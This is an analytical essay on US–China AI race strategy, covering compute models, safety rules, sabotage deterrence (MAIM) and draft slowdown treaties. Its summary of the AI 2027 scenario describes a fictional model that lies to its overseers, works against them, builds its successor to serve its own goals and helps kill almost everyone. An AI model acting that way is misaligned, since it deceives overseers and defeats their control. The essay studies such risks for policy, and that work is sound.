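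A country can therefore spend its lead on safety only if a national rule binds its companies or the companies merge. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. If such audits led every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the companies in Gan's model would respond by moving the other 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

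Publishing every discovery immediately would also end the race in his model, because no company could get ahead. But Chinese companies would read the same papers, so American companies would give up their advantage over foreign ones unless they could share results only with each other.

### The two endings of AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes what might happen if a company spent its lead on safety, and what might happen if it kept the same lead unspent. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, has automated its research with a model named Agent-4. China's leading developer is about two months behind, after stealing an earlier model. In late 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers find suggestive but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned and has been working against them. A small committee of company leaders and government officials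 must decide whether to stop using it.

In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain continues development because a pause might hand the lead to China. It applies quick fixes to its AI, Agent-4, that remove the warning signs but leave the cause. Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4's own goals, and the government gives that successor more and more control over the economy and the military. American and Chinese AIs later agree on a joint successor, supposedly to keep the peace, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

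In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and confirms that the model has been lying. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and goes back to an older, weaker model. It then builds new models that reason in plain English, so that people can read their reasoning. To keep China from overtaking, the US government gives OpenBrain the compute of the other American companies. The alignment work succeeds within months, and the United States builds an aligned superintelligence.

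The scenario is a story by people who want more caution, and its outcomes are not evidence about what would happen. It is most useful for showing what the better ending requires. The researchers have to catch the model in time, the committee has to act on incomplete evidence, and alignment has to be solvable in months. The scenario describes its own technical assumptions as optimistic. Two months would not have been enough without the extra compute. Getting that compute also ended the contest between American companies and left a handful of people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built.

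### Safety rules that cost little

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that most proposed safety rules are far less burdensome than a pause. He is replying to opponents of regulation, who often argue that any safety rule would help China win. The Californian and New York bills he considers would make large companies publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models can help attack infrastructure or build biological weapons.

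Two nonprofits that already do such tests spend $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allows $25 million for a company to do the same. Training a next-generation model might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add about 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. He allows another 1% for later demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. A tenfold advantage in compute over China would then shrink to about 9.8-fold.

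Alexander equates the tenfold advantage with one to two years of progress. At that rate, a 2% cost uses up three to six days of the lead. Even if he has greatly overstated how much time the chips are worth, the loss would still be a matter of days. Astral Codex Ten points out that selling China advanced chips could shrink the same advantage to about twofold, yet some of the loudest opponents of safety rules support those sales.

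The safeguards that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face attack suggest that Alexander's estimate may become too low. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. If a company had to spend that share of all its compute on monitoring, Alexander's conversion would put the delay at one to two months. That is an upper limit, since much of the company's compute is used for other work, but it is much longer than a few days. As models grow more dangerous, serious precautions may delay a company about as much as a short slowdown would.

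Some rules could also lengthen the lead by making companies protect their models from spies, or by making chips report their location so that they are harder to smuggle. Alexander distinguishes these from laws that burden ordinary users of AI, such as a Colorado law requiring yearly reviews for discrimination. He thinks China hopes to win by putting AI to use faster, so he considers those laws a greater handicap than safety tests. But a rule that barely delays AI companies doesn't add much time for alignment, because even if it reveals a danger, someone still has to decide to slow down.

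### Why some domestic rules backfire

If a government slows its own companies while a rival keeps going, the choice of rule matters a great deal. Gan compares several rules. A risk ceiling lets companies go as fast as they like until the danger per month reaches a set level, then slows them to stay under it. An old-model rule makes researchers work with an AI from some months earlier. A fixed split reserves set shares of compute for research and safety for the whole period.

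| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe from either country | Part that comes from the follower's AI | Shortest catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races: 50% research, 5% safety | 80% | 13 points | 9.9 months |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 1.5 months |
| Old-model rule | 87% | 36 points | 3.9 months |
| 12-month pause, compute to customers | 71% | 18 points | Overtaken |
| 50% research, 25% safety | 57% | 16 points | 9.9 months |
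| Fixed split: 5% research, 25% safety | 41% | 31 points | 4.5 months |
| 12-month pause, compute to safety | 29% | 10 points | None by the end |

Without a rival, the risk ceiling would lower the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%. Even then, the gain is modest because the ceiling limits the risk in each month but not the number of months. A risk of 5% a month adds up to nearly two thirds over 20 months.

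When the leader has a rival, the ceiling delays it at the worst time, mostly near the end of takeoff, when models are most dangerous. The follower continues at full speed and almost catches up. It then has a highly capable model but much less safety knowledge, because Gan assumes that it learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Two countries therefore have very dangerous AI for many months, whereas in a race one of them would have finished quickly. The old-model rule fails for the same reason, since it also sets the leader back most when progress is fastest.

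The fixed split slows the leader from the beginning. By Gan's formulas, takeoff lasts about 33 months instead of 18, and safety research runs about 1.6 times as fast because it has five times its usual share of compute. By the end of takeoff, the leader has about three times as much safety knowledge as it would in a race. The follower gets closer than in a race but does not catch up.

Much of the benefit comes from safety research rather than delay. Raising the safety share to 25% without slowing research, and taking the increase from customers, lowers the risk from 80% to 57%. With only 5% for safety, the best constant research share is 2.5%, which also leaves a 57% risk. Slowing research too much would lose the lead. A research share of 0.06% would suit American companies if they had no foreign rival, but it would let the follower overtake after about 14 months.

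The ranking depends on the assumption that the follower never changes its behavior. A real rival might speed up when it saw a chance to overtake, which would make the ceiling perform worse, or it might slow down when the leader did. In Gan's model, takeoff also accelerates steeply. If progress were steadier, less of the delay from a ceiling would come at the end. These assumptions make his result a poor basis for choosing exact percentages, but it is still a good reason to check what a rule does when a rival is close.

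### What the winner does with its power

All the figures in that table assume that the first country to finish takeoff ends the danger from the other one. If the follower also goes on to build superintelligence, the chance of catastrophe is 99% in a race, 94% after the leader's 12-month pause and 86% with the fixed split. So the leader's care protects the world only if the leader also stops its rival, makes its rival's AI safe or defends everyone against that AI. Each of these requires power over other countries or their cooperation.

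Aschenbrenner accepts this, and wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. He also warns that a dictator with superintelligence could watch every citizen and command robot soldiers and police that never disobey, which would remove the threat of a coup or a revolt. Anthropic similarly notes that authoritarian rule has always depended on people willing to enforce it, and that AI may end that dependence.

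Both direct the warning mainly at China, but an elected government also depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse an illegal order. If AI replaces them, a president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs far fewer people to cooperate. A company's unelected chief executive could be in the same position if the company reached superintelligence first. Solving alignment does not help with this, because an AI that reliably pursues what its operators intend will also do so when they intend to keep power for themselves.

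One reply is that if somebody is going to have this power, it should be a country with courts, elections and a free press. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the right values are, but he trusts democracies because they let people disagree and correct mistakes. This is a strong reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. It is a weaker reason to prefer a lead to an agreement under which neither country gets unmatched power, and it relies on institutions that superintelligence might let a leader bypass.

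Supporters can also point out that the United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to rule the world. But it had few bombs, needed thousands of people to build and deliver them, and faced a large Soviet army in Europe. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. If he is right, most of those limits would not apply to a country that had it.

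A third reply is to share the power. Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to lead, and would promise China noninterference and a share of the benefits if it accepts limits on dangerous AI. The alliance would check its leader only if the other members controlled something the leader needs, such as chip factories, or could stop a model from running. China would have no way to enforce the promise once the United States had superintelligence. Any enforceable guarantee would have to be in place beforehand, while both sides still had something to withhold.

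Checks on power inside the leading country would have to be ready by the same deadline. The controls in the White House Accord, as Gan describes them, cover dangerous capabilities and alignment, but not who may give a model orders. Governments could require several independent people to approve the most consequential uses, or have outsiders confirm that a model does not secretly obey anyone and refuses to help anyone seize power. Designing and testing these measures would compete with alignment work for the months that the lead provides.

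The leader could also reduce its need for force by sharing what it learns about safety. In Gan's model, if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress and then finishes takeoff on its own, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe instead of 94%. That is worse than the 29% chance if the leader's victory ends the danger everywhere, but neither country has to dominate the other.

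## Sabotage and preventive war against a leader

Gan's estimates of how long a leader can pause assume that the follower only does research. A follower that expects to lose can instead accept the leader's victory, bargain for limits before superintelligence exists, or use coercion, from sanctions to secret sabotage to war.

States sometimes accept a loss of power. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 without a major war, and Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power. But Britain could expect the Americans to treat it decently. China has less reason to expect that from a United States with superintelligence, since American governments have sometimes tried to overthrow governments they saw as hostile.

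### Why a rival may not believe a promise of restraint

AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) argues that if Chinese planners thought the United States was about to build superintelligence, they would have to either attack or accept permanent subordination. They might choose limited strikes, hoping not to provoke full nuclear retaliation.

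A bargain would be better for both sides, but the future winner cannot make its promises binding. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Suppose the two countries are competing over something worth 100 points. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 20 points by fighting.

| Outcome | Follower gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 30 | 30 |
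| The leader builds superintelligence and keeps a promise to share | 35 | 65 |
| The leader builds superintelligence and breaks the promise | 5 | 95 |

Both countries prefer the promise to war, but once the leader has superintelligence, nobody can make it hand over the 35 points. A follower that expects to get only 5 will fight now for 30, even if the leader's promise was sincere.

Suppose the follower would keep 50 points if superintelligence turned out not to be decisive. It would then be better off going to war whenever it thought the chance of being dominated was above 44%. It should never attack if it would lose more than 45 points in the war, as it surely would in a nuclear war. Sabotage is more tempting. If an act of sabotage reliably stopped the leader and the follower lost only 5 points by it, the follower would be better off at any chance of being dominated above 11%.

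In principle, the leader could commit in advance to limits on its AI. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of this debate, Delaney suggests that the United States could design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any new AI without the same safeguard. But he thinks the Americans may be reluctant to give up so much freedom. Even if the commitment were credible, the leader could still lose control of its AI, which would threaten the follower too.

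*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that make preventive war more or less likely. A RAND study quoted by Import AI finds that it is most likely if national leaders expect human-level AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Largely the same beliefs make people want a lead over rivals.

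In a collection published by RAND and Perry World House, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared nuclear arsenal or defend perfectly against one. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys and other means of delivery. If he is right, China could keep its independence after losing the race to superintelligence and would have much less reason to strike. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that governments act on what they believe, so one that wrongly fears a rival is about to neutralise its arsenal may attack anyway.

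### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang try to turn this danger into a source of stability. They expect rivals to sabotage the AI project of any state that tries to use it to dominate the world. If every state knows this, none should try. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in return.

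They predict that states will practice MAIM anyway, and they recommend that states strengthen it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, and that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time, easy to trace and almost certain to bring devastating retaliation, and that none of this clearly holds for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that MAIM stops a project before it succeeds and doesn't depend on retaliation, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can trace the sabotage. But the threat works only if states can see a rival's project, disable it, understand what would provoke an attack, and keep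 the conflict from spreading.

### Seeing the project

Frontier data centers are hard to hide because they use enormous amounts of power and give off a lot of heat. But finding one doesn't reveal what its chips are doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that counting chips misses advances in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025.

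The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and attack. Or it might overlook a new method and do nothing until too late. Each side could also decide to strike early because it expects the other to do so. More spying would reduce some of these errors, but information about how close a rival is to superintelligence may also help the spying country catch up, so the rival will try harder to hide it.

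Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) considers this circular, because a state would need the information from inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The state could instead threaten more visible targets, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, but the other side would have reason to resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the danger comes from poor information, but this doesn't show that states can see enough to target the right project.

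### Disabling it

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that AI companies are easy to disrupt because they depend on a few very large sites, their security is poor, and powerful states could block their supply of the best chips for months or years. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that attacks would work, since companies could spread training over many places, protect their data centers or rebuild them. MIRI adds that developers can restore a saved copy of a model after sabotage. In the tabletop exercises MIRI's essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed progress but never stopped it.

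Under Gan's assumptions, an attacker would have to destroy three quarters of a company's chips to halve its pace of research. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, losing half the chips would slow the company by only 29%, and with compute doubling every six months, it would have replaced them six months later. Cutting off the supply of new chips would make the effect last longer, but better software would still make up for some of the loss. At the rate of software improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a company that lost two thirds of its chips could reach the same level with the remaining third about a year later than planned.

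Spreading chips over more sites makes each site less important, but it also makes training harder to coordinate. It would take the leader time and money, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider useful in itself because those resources cannot go to research. They also expect that a rival would reveal its hostile aims if it protected its project and refused to negotiate. But under the security dilemma, a country that only fears attack might do the same.

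Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether even effective sabotage would deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote their argument that a country would lose its program either way, by stopping or by being attacked, so it might as well continue. But a country loses somewhat less by stopping capability research than by having its data centers destroyed, because it can still use its chips for customers or safety research. The threat is therefore a better deterrent if the data centers are valuable for other purposes.

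### Deciding when to attack

The best-known proposal sets the red line, the point at which an attack becomes justified, at fully automated AI research by thousands of AIs. MIRI says this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. AI also takes over research gradually, so a country could keep advancing in steps that each seem too small to be worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where the limit is. Minor sabotage could also serve as a warning before anything worse. This is a fair answer to the demand for precision, but the warnings take time, because a government has to notice the change, convince itself, warn its rival, wait for an answer and decide whether to go further.

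Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months to years between automated research and superintelligence. The MIRI researcher David Abecassis thinks it could take days or weeks, which would leave no time for warnings. Even Gan's 18-month takeoff might be too short, because a rival that became certain only when the leader had covered half the distance to superintelligence would have about three months for the whole sequence. A rival willing to act on weaker evidence would have longer, but would be more likely to attack by mistake.

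For this reason, MIRI would put the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Governments can monitor both more easily than they can judge what a model can do. But the threat would then also stop much useful AI. States would also have to agree that building a large data center, which is now normal business, could justify an attack.

### Keeping the conflict small

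*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes starting with covert sabotage and moving to open attack only if that fails. It also recommends building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But Wildeford and Delaney point out that the target can make threats too. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if the Americans expect that, they won't take the threat of sabotage seriously.

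This makes quiet sabotage more likely than missile strikes, though sabotage is less likely to stop a determined country. A war that had already begun for another reason, for example over Taiwan, would remove much of the restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja think that Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might prefer a preventive war if it had no hope of disrupting the leader's project or stealing its models.

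Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance that all three happen is about 25%. These numbers are his own judgments, but they show that the threat can fail even if each step is more likely than not. His figures also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down.

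Some researchers would rather make attacks unnecessary. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also aims to deter conflict through resilience, without disrupting American progress. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to prevent it. That could make war less likely, but it wouldn't give alignment researchers more time.

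### What Stuxnet achieved

The computer worm Stuxnet is the best-known modern case of one state sabotaging another's strategic technology. It damaged centrifuges used to enrich uranium at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel.

MIRI says Stuxnet probably disabled 11% of the centrifuges it could have hit, or about 1,000 of the 9,000 or so then at Natanz. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that it set Iran's program back by 18 months to two years, though other experts thought the delay was shorter. Iran replaced the machines and kept building more, and it had about 19,000 by 2015, when it accepted limits on its program. Iranian hackers attacked the websites of American banks between 2011 and 2013, and US prosecutors later charged seven men who they said had worked for the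 Iranian government. Stuxnet may have been one motive, but the United States was also imposing heavy sanctions at the time.

Sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear program but did not stop it. Iran accepted limits only after years of sanctions and negotiation, and the dispute resumed when the agreement failed. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

The same proportional damage would delay an AI company very little. If compute doubles every six months, the company would replace 11% of its chips in about a month. An 18-month delay would be far more valuable, since it is as long as Gan's entire takeoff, but Stuxnet's effect depended on machines that Iran could not replace quickly. Iran also had no nuclear weapons and could do only limited harm to the United States. An attack on American or Chinese data centers would be much riskier, so Iran's restrained response is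 a poor guide to how either country would respond.

### What the threat means for a lead and for an agreement

A visible lead may invite attack, and using it to pause gives the rival more time to carry one out. A 12-month pause would stretch Gan's takeoff from 18 months to 30. The pause might also calm the rival, which could see that it was catching up. But the leader would have to let the rival see that it had stopped, while keeping its models secret enough to prevent theft. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of computer security so that rivals can watch each other's projects, but anyone relying on a lead would want that security. Aschenbrenner's plan to enforce American rules on the world after winning would make the rival even harder to reassure.

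Sarah Kreps, in the collection published by RAND, raises a different objection to going slowly. She thinks the period before human-level AI arrives is the most dangerous, when nobody knows what rivals have or intend, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. If she is right, a slowdown would prolong the danger unless the two countries used it to learn more about each other. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed itself causes accidents and conflict. The two countries could slow down and still adopt the openness Kreps proposes.

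Sabotage could also force a leader to slow down, but the delay would be less useful than a planned pause. An attack on a data center would stop safety research there too, so people would learn less during the delay, and the leader would be eager to make up the lost time. Delaney notes that someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long pause might accept even military strikes to get one, while someone more worried about nuclear war would not. A negotiated pause offers the same time without this tradeoff.

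The threat of sabotage is more useful for getting and keeping an agreement. It gives the leader a reason to negotiate while it is still ahead, and gives both sides a way to respond if the other cheats. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without a way to detect and stop violations. But a threat can encourage compliance only if the country making it will hold back when the other side complies. If China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own, the United States would have reason to retaliate rather than slow down. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American AI. Inspectors could then supply information that spies cannot, and the two countries could set their limits early enough to leave time to respond to cheating without going to war.

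## Agreements to slow down: proposed terms and the case for them

An agreement to slow down would limit AI development in several countries at once. Proposals differ in what they limit, whom they bind and when the limits end.

The most common limit is a cap on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Developers can calculate this before training, but nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do. As training methods improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models, so a fixed cap gradually allows stronger ones. Governments could therefore also restrict research into better methods, though this is harder to check and interferes more with people's freedom. They could limit the stock of chips to prevent anyone from quickly starting a large secret project, but hospitals and ordinary businesses would also have fewer chips. Or they could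 limit deployment, meaning who may run a model and for what purposes, which becomes necessary once a dangerous model exists.

Most diplomacy about AI does not limit what companies can build. Hotlines help governments explain accidents to each other, shared testing standards let them compare results, and rules that people must take part in military decisions restrict only how armies use models. Such measures can still be a first step. Scher and colleagues at MIRI would begin with transparency and confidence-building and work up to a full halt. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

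### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025 Scher and colleagues published a complete draft treaty with 15 articles and a commentary. They describe its numbers as best guesses. In Article I, each country would promise not to build superintelligence, to stop anyone in its territory from building it, and not to obstruct reasonable measures against countries that don't join. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

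Article III puts the United States and China in charge through an Executive Council. Other powerful states may join the Council later, and every member must consent to its decisions. A technical body does the daily work. In an emergency, its director can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

Article IV limits training by the number of floating-point operations, the basic calculations that AI chips perform.

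| Size of the training run | What the draft allows |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Anyone may do it without asking |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23, on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

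The ban begins at about a third of the compute that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024. Scher and colleagues chose such a low limit because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because methods will probably improve before any agreement takes effect. By mid-2025 there were already 50 to 100 models above the limit, and anyone could download many of them, so the draft restricts further training of these models but lets people keep using them.

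Under Article V, countries have 120 days to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. Private owners still own their chips and can use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The 16-chip threshold fits the training limits. At half their top speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years.

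Article VI places chip factories under supervision, blocks nearly all sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to outsiders, and lets the Council cap yearly production. Article VII has inspectors check what the chips are doing. Owners must switch off any chips that inspectors cannot check.

Articles VIII and IX restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training spread over many small sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. The technical body decides which projects to ban and which only to monitor. Nobody may fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as finding new drugs, may continue.

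Without such restrictions, the training limits would soon stop working. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 operations will achieve what takes 10^24 today. Sixteen chips could do in a week what now takes them two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

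Articles X and XI provide for inspections and set deadlines of a few days for answering complaints. Article XII allows force against any country, inside or outside the agreement, that is building superintelligence or is about to. Members can begin with sanctions and move on to sabotage, seizure of chips or attacks on data centers. The attacker has to explain publicly what would make it stop, and may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government. This turns the threat behind MAIM into a written rule. Other members promise not to retaliate, but a country outside the agreement has made no such promise and could fight back.

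Article XIII lets the technical body test new models to see whether the limits need changing, and Article XIV lets the Council amend the text. Under Article XV, the agreement has no end date. A country can leave after 12 months' notice, but must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues admit that such barriers may fail. North Korea, for example, left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

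### The terms in AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation in the form of a story. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the United States and China had done nothing. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

The two countries make their deal in 2029 and stop nearly all large-scale AI research for about six months. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centers that each side's auditors can enter. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring equipment would take a year or two to get ready.

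In the early 2030s, development resumes under a ceiling on how capable models may be. Both countries raise the ceiling together, and today's companies keep building models and selling them worldwide. The countries stop raising the ceiling in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts.

The deal limits AI-driven economic growth as well as AI research, because such growth could start an arms race of its own. If two economies begin at the same size, and one grows by 150% a year and the other by 100%, the first will be about nine times as large after ten years. The countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor.

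The pause ends in 2040, when aligned AI takes over what *Introducing Plan A* calls the sovereignty layer of government, while people continue to decide policy. For instance, an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. In the story, superintelligence follows soon afterwards. The essay says this timing is for narrative flow, and that the AIs could take until 2100 if they wanted that long to be sure superintelligence was safe.

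The most unusual term is open research. *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, recommends that companies publish nearly all their code, experiments and training methods. Some data centers would run only approved models, while others would train new ones and do research. Anyone could rent time in the research data centers and experiment on the newest models, which would let many more people work on alignment. Outsiders could also see whether a company had trained its AI to be secretly loyal to the company.

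Openness would also weaken the incentive to take dangerous shortcuts. Researchers can now read much of a model's reasoning because the model writes it in ordinary language. A company might gain an advantage from a model that reasons in a form nobody can read, but the advantage would hardly be worth the danger if rivals could copy the design immediately.

Only the model weights and some data stay secret. To make the weights harder to steal, the research centers may send out no more than about one megabyte per second, and the public gets a copy of everything they send. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection could take 86 gigabytes a day, or a one-terabyte model in 12 days, so the cap protects the weights only if models become far larger or someone checks what is leaving.

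Open research also helps secret projects. The supplement's guess is that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak with open research, compared with 47% if auditors censored what came out and 14% if researchers had to stay inside sealed sites. The AI Futures Project accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about secret projects, and because regulators would also limit how fast algorithms improve. Its staff say they are not security experts. They also expect the leading companies and much of the US government to dislike the idea, and admit that companies might avoid studying their models' misbehavior if they could not keep the results private.

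### What each proposal permits

| | MIRI's draft | *AI 2040* |
|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose models | Only small ones | Stronger ones until 2035, then a pause |
| Research on better methods | Restricted, and partly banned | Open to the public, at a limited pace |
| Chips | Large clusters in declared sites, with a possible cap on production | Nearly all in jointly audited sites, with production continuing |
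| Use of AI | Existing models and specialised AI | The newest models, with extra monitoring of dangerous uses |
| Planned end | Years of success in alignment, expert agreement, and controls on misuse | Near-certainty that the AIs are aligned, perhaps in 2040 |
| What could end it sooner | Withdrawal, or a secret project | Collapse of the deal, a secret project, or training that needs few chips |

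MIRI's proposed halt would come before anyone built the expert-level AI that the AI Futures Project wants to use for alignment work. Alignment research would therefore be slower, but people would not have to contain AI that might be working against them.

MIRI's plan has also become harder to carry out. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research, so governments could concentrate on preventing new training. By August 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 was designing and running alignment experiments at Anthropic. If models like it can also find better training methods, governments would have to monitor how people use existing models too.

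Both proposals leave AI companies in private hands. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that this would last, arguing that a government frightened enough to make the deal would probably take over the companies, and that American law already gives it ways to do so. State ownership might make the deal easier to enforce, but it would also put the most capable AI under one government's direct control.

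### Why both countries might gain

The case for an agreement begins with the claim that superintelligence nobody can control would be a disaster for both the United States and China, whichever built it. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. A government that thinks control will be easy has no reason to accept this argument. The United States also needs more persuading than China, since it would lose its lead in a halt, while *Introducing Plan A* suggests that China would welcome an enforced tie.

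Supporters also argue that only a few parties have to agree at first. The United States and China have most of the leading developers, and together they have enough influence to bring in most other states.

Inspectors can enforce the limits by counting chips. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. China is building its own supply chain, but this is a lesser weakness because China would be one of the two countries running the agreement. The more serious weakness is that counting chips works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of them.

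The last part of the case is that the halt can end well. Otherwise, governments would have to choose between a permanent ban and a later race. MIRI relies on patient research to provide the way out, and the AI Futures Project relies on research by contained AI.

### Third countries and private groups

Other countries could undermine an agreement between the United States and China by continuing to develop AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. *Introducing Plan A* treats this as a smaller risk because its author thinks no other country could do much with AI.

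*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues the opposite, that other countries could build frontier AI together by pooling their data, computing and researchers. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, a country other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the available talent, since it counts people who left long ago for American companies, though the paper expresses hope that some would return for an inspiring project. It also acknowledges that keeping up with a moving frontier would probably take much more money. A pause by the United States and China would remove that difficulty, because the frontier would stop moving. The other countries would then matter more than they do now, so they need to join the agreement early.

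Both proposals encourage countries to join by giving members access to chips and AI, and MIRI's draft also denies chips to outsiders. Taiwan is hard to include because it makes most of the world's advanced chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a separate agreement with the agency and the United States. Nobody has an equally good answer for a nuclear-armed state that refuses to join, since attacking its data centers could start a war worse than the danger the attack was meant to prevent.

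A private group would need fewer resources than a state to break MIRI's rules. About 200 linked H100s, which cost some $6 million at 2025 prices, could reach the training limit of 10^24 operations in two months. A model trained with that much computation would not be dangerous with today's methods, and Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly to leave this safety margin. But a new method that needed far fewer chips could remove the margin, and if the method were published, everyone would have it at once. A research ban makes such a discovery less likely, though a small team working in secret might still make it.

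### Science and liberty

A ban on publishing or teaching certain ideas would be a severe restriction on science. Scher and colleagues agree that such bans are normally a bad idea, but argue that this one is narrow. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. But a better method for training language models may also improve medical models, so officials would often have to guess where a piece of research might lead.

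American law has some precedents. Since 1946 it has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. In 1979 officials tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech. Until 1996 the US government also used arms-export rules to hold back private work on cryptography, which now protects ordinary online payments. The risk is that rules that keep dangerous ideas from spreading can also delay very useful ones.

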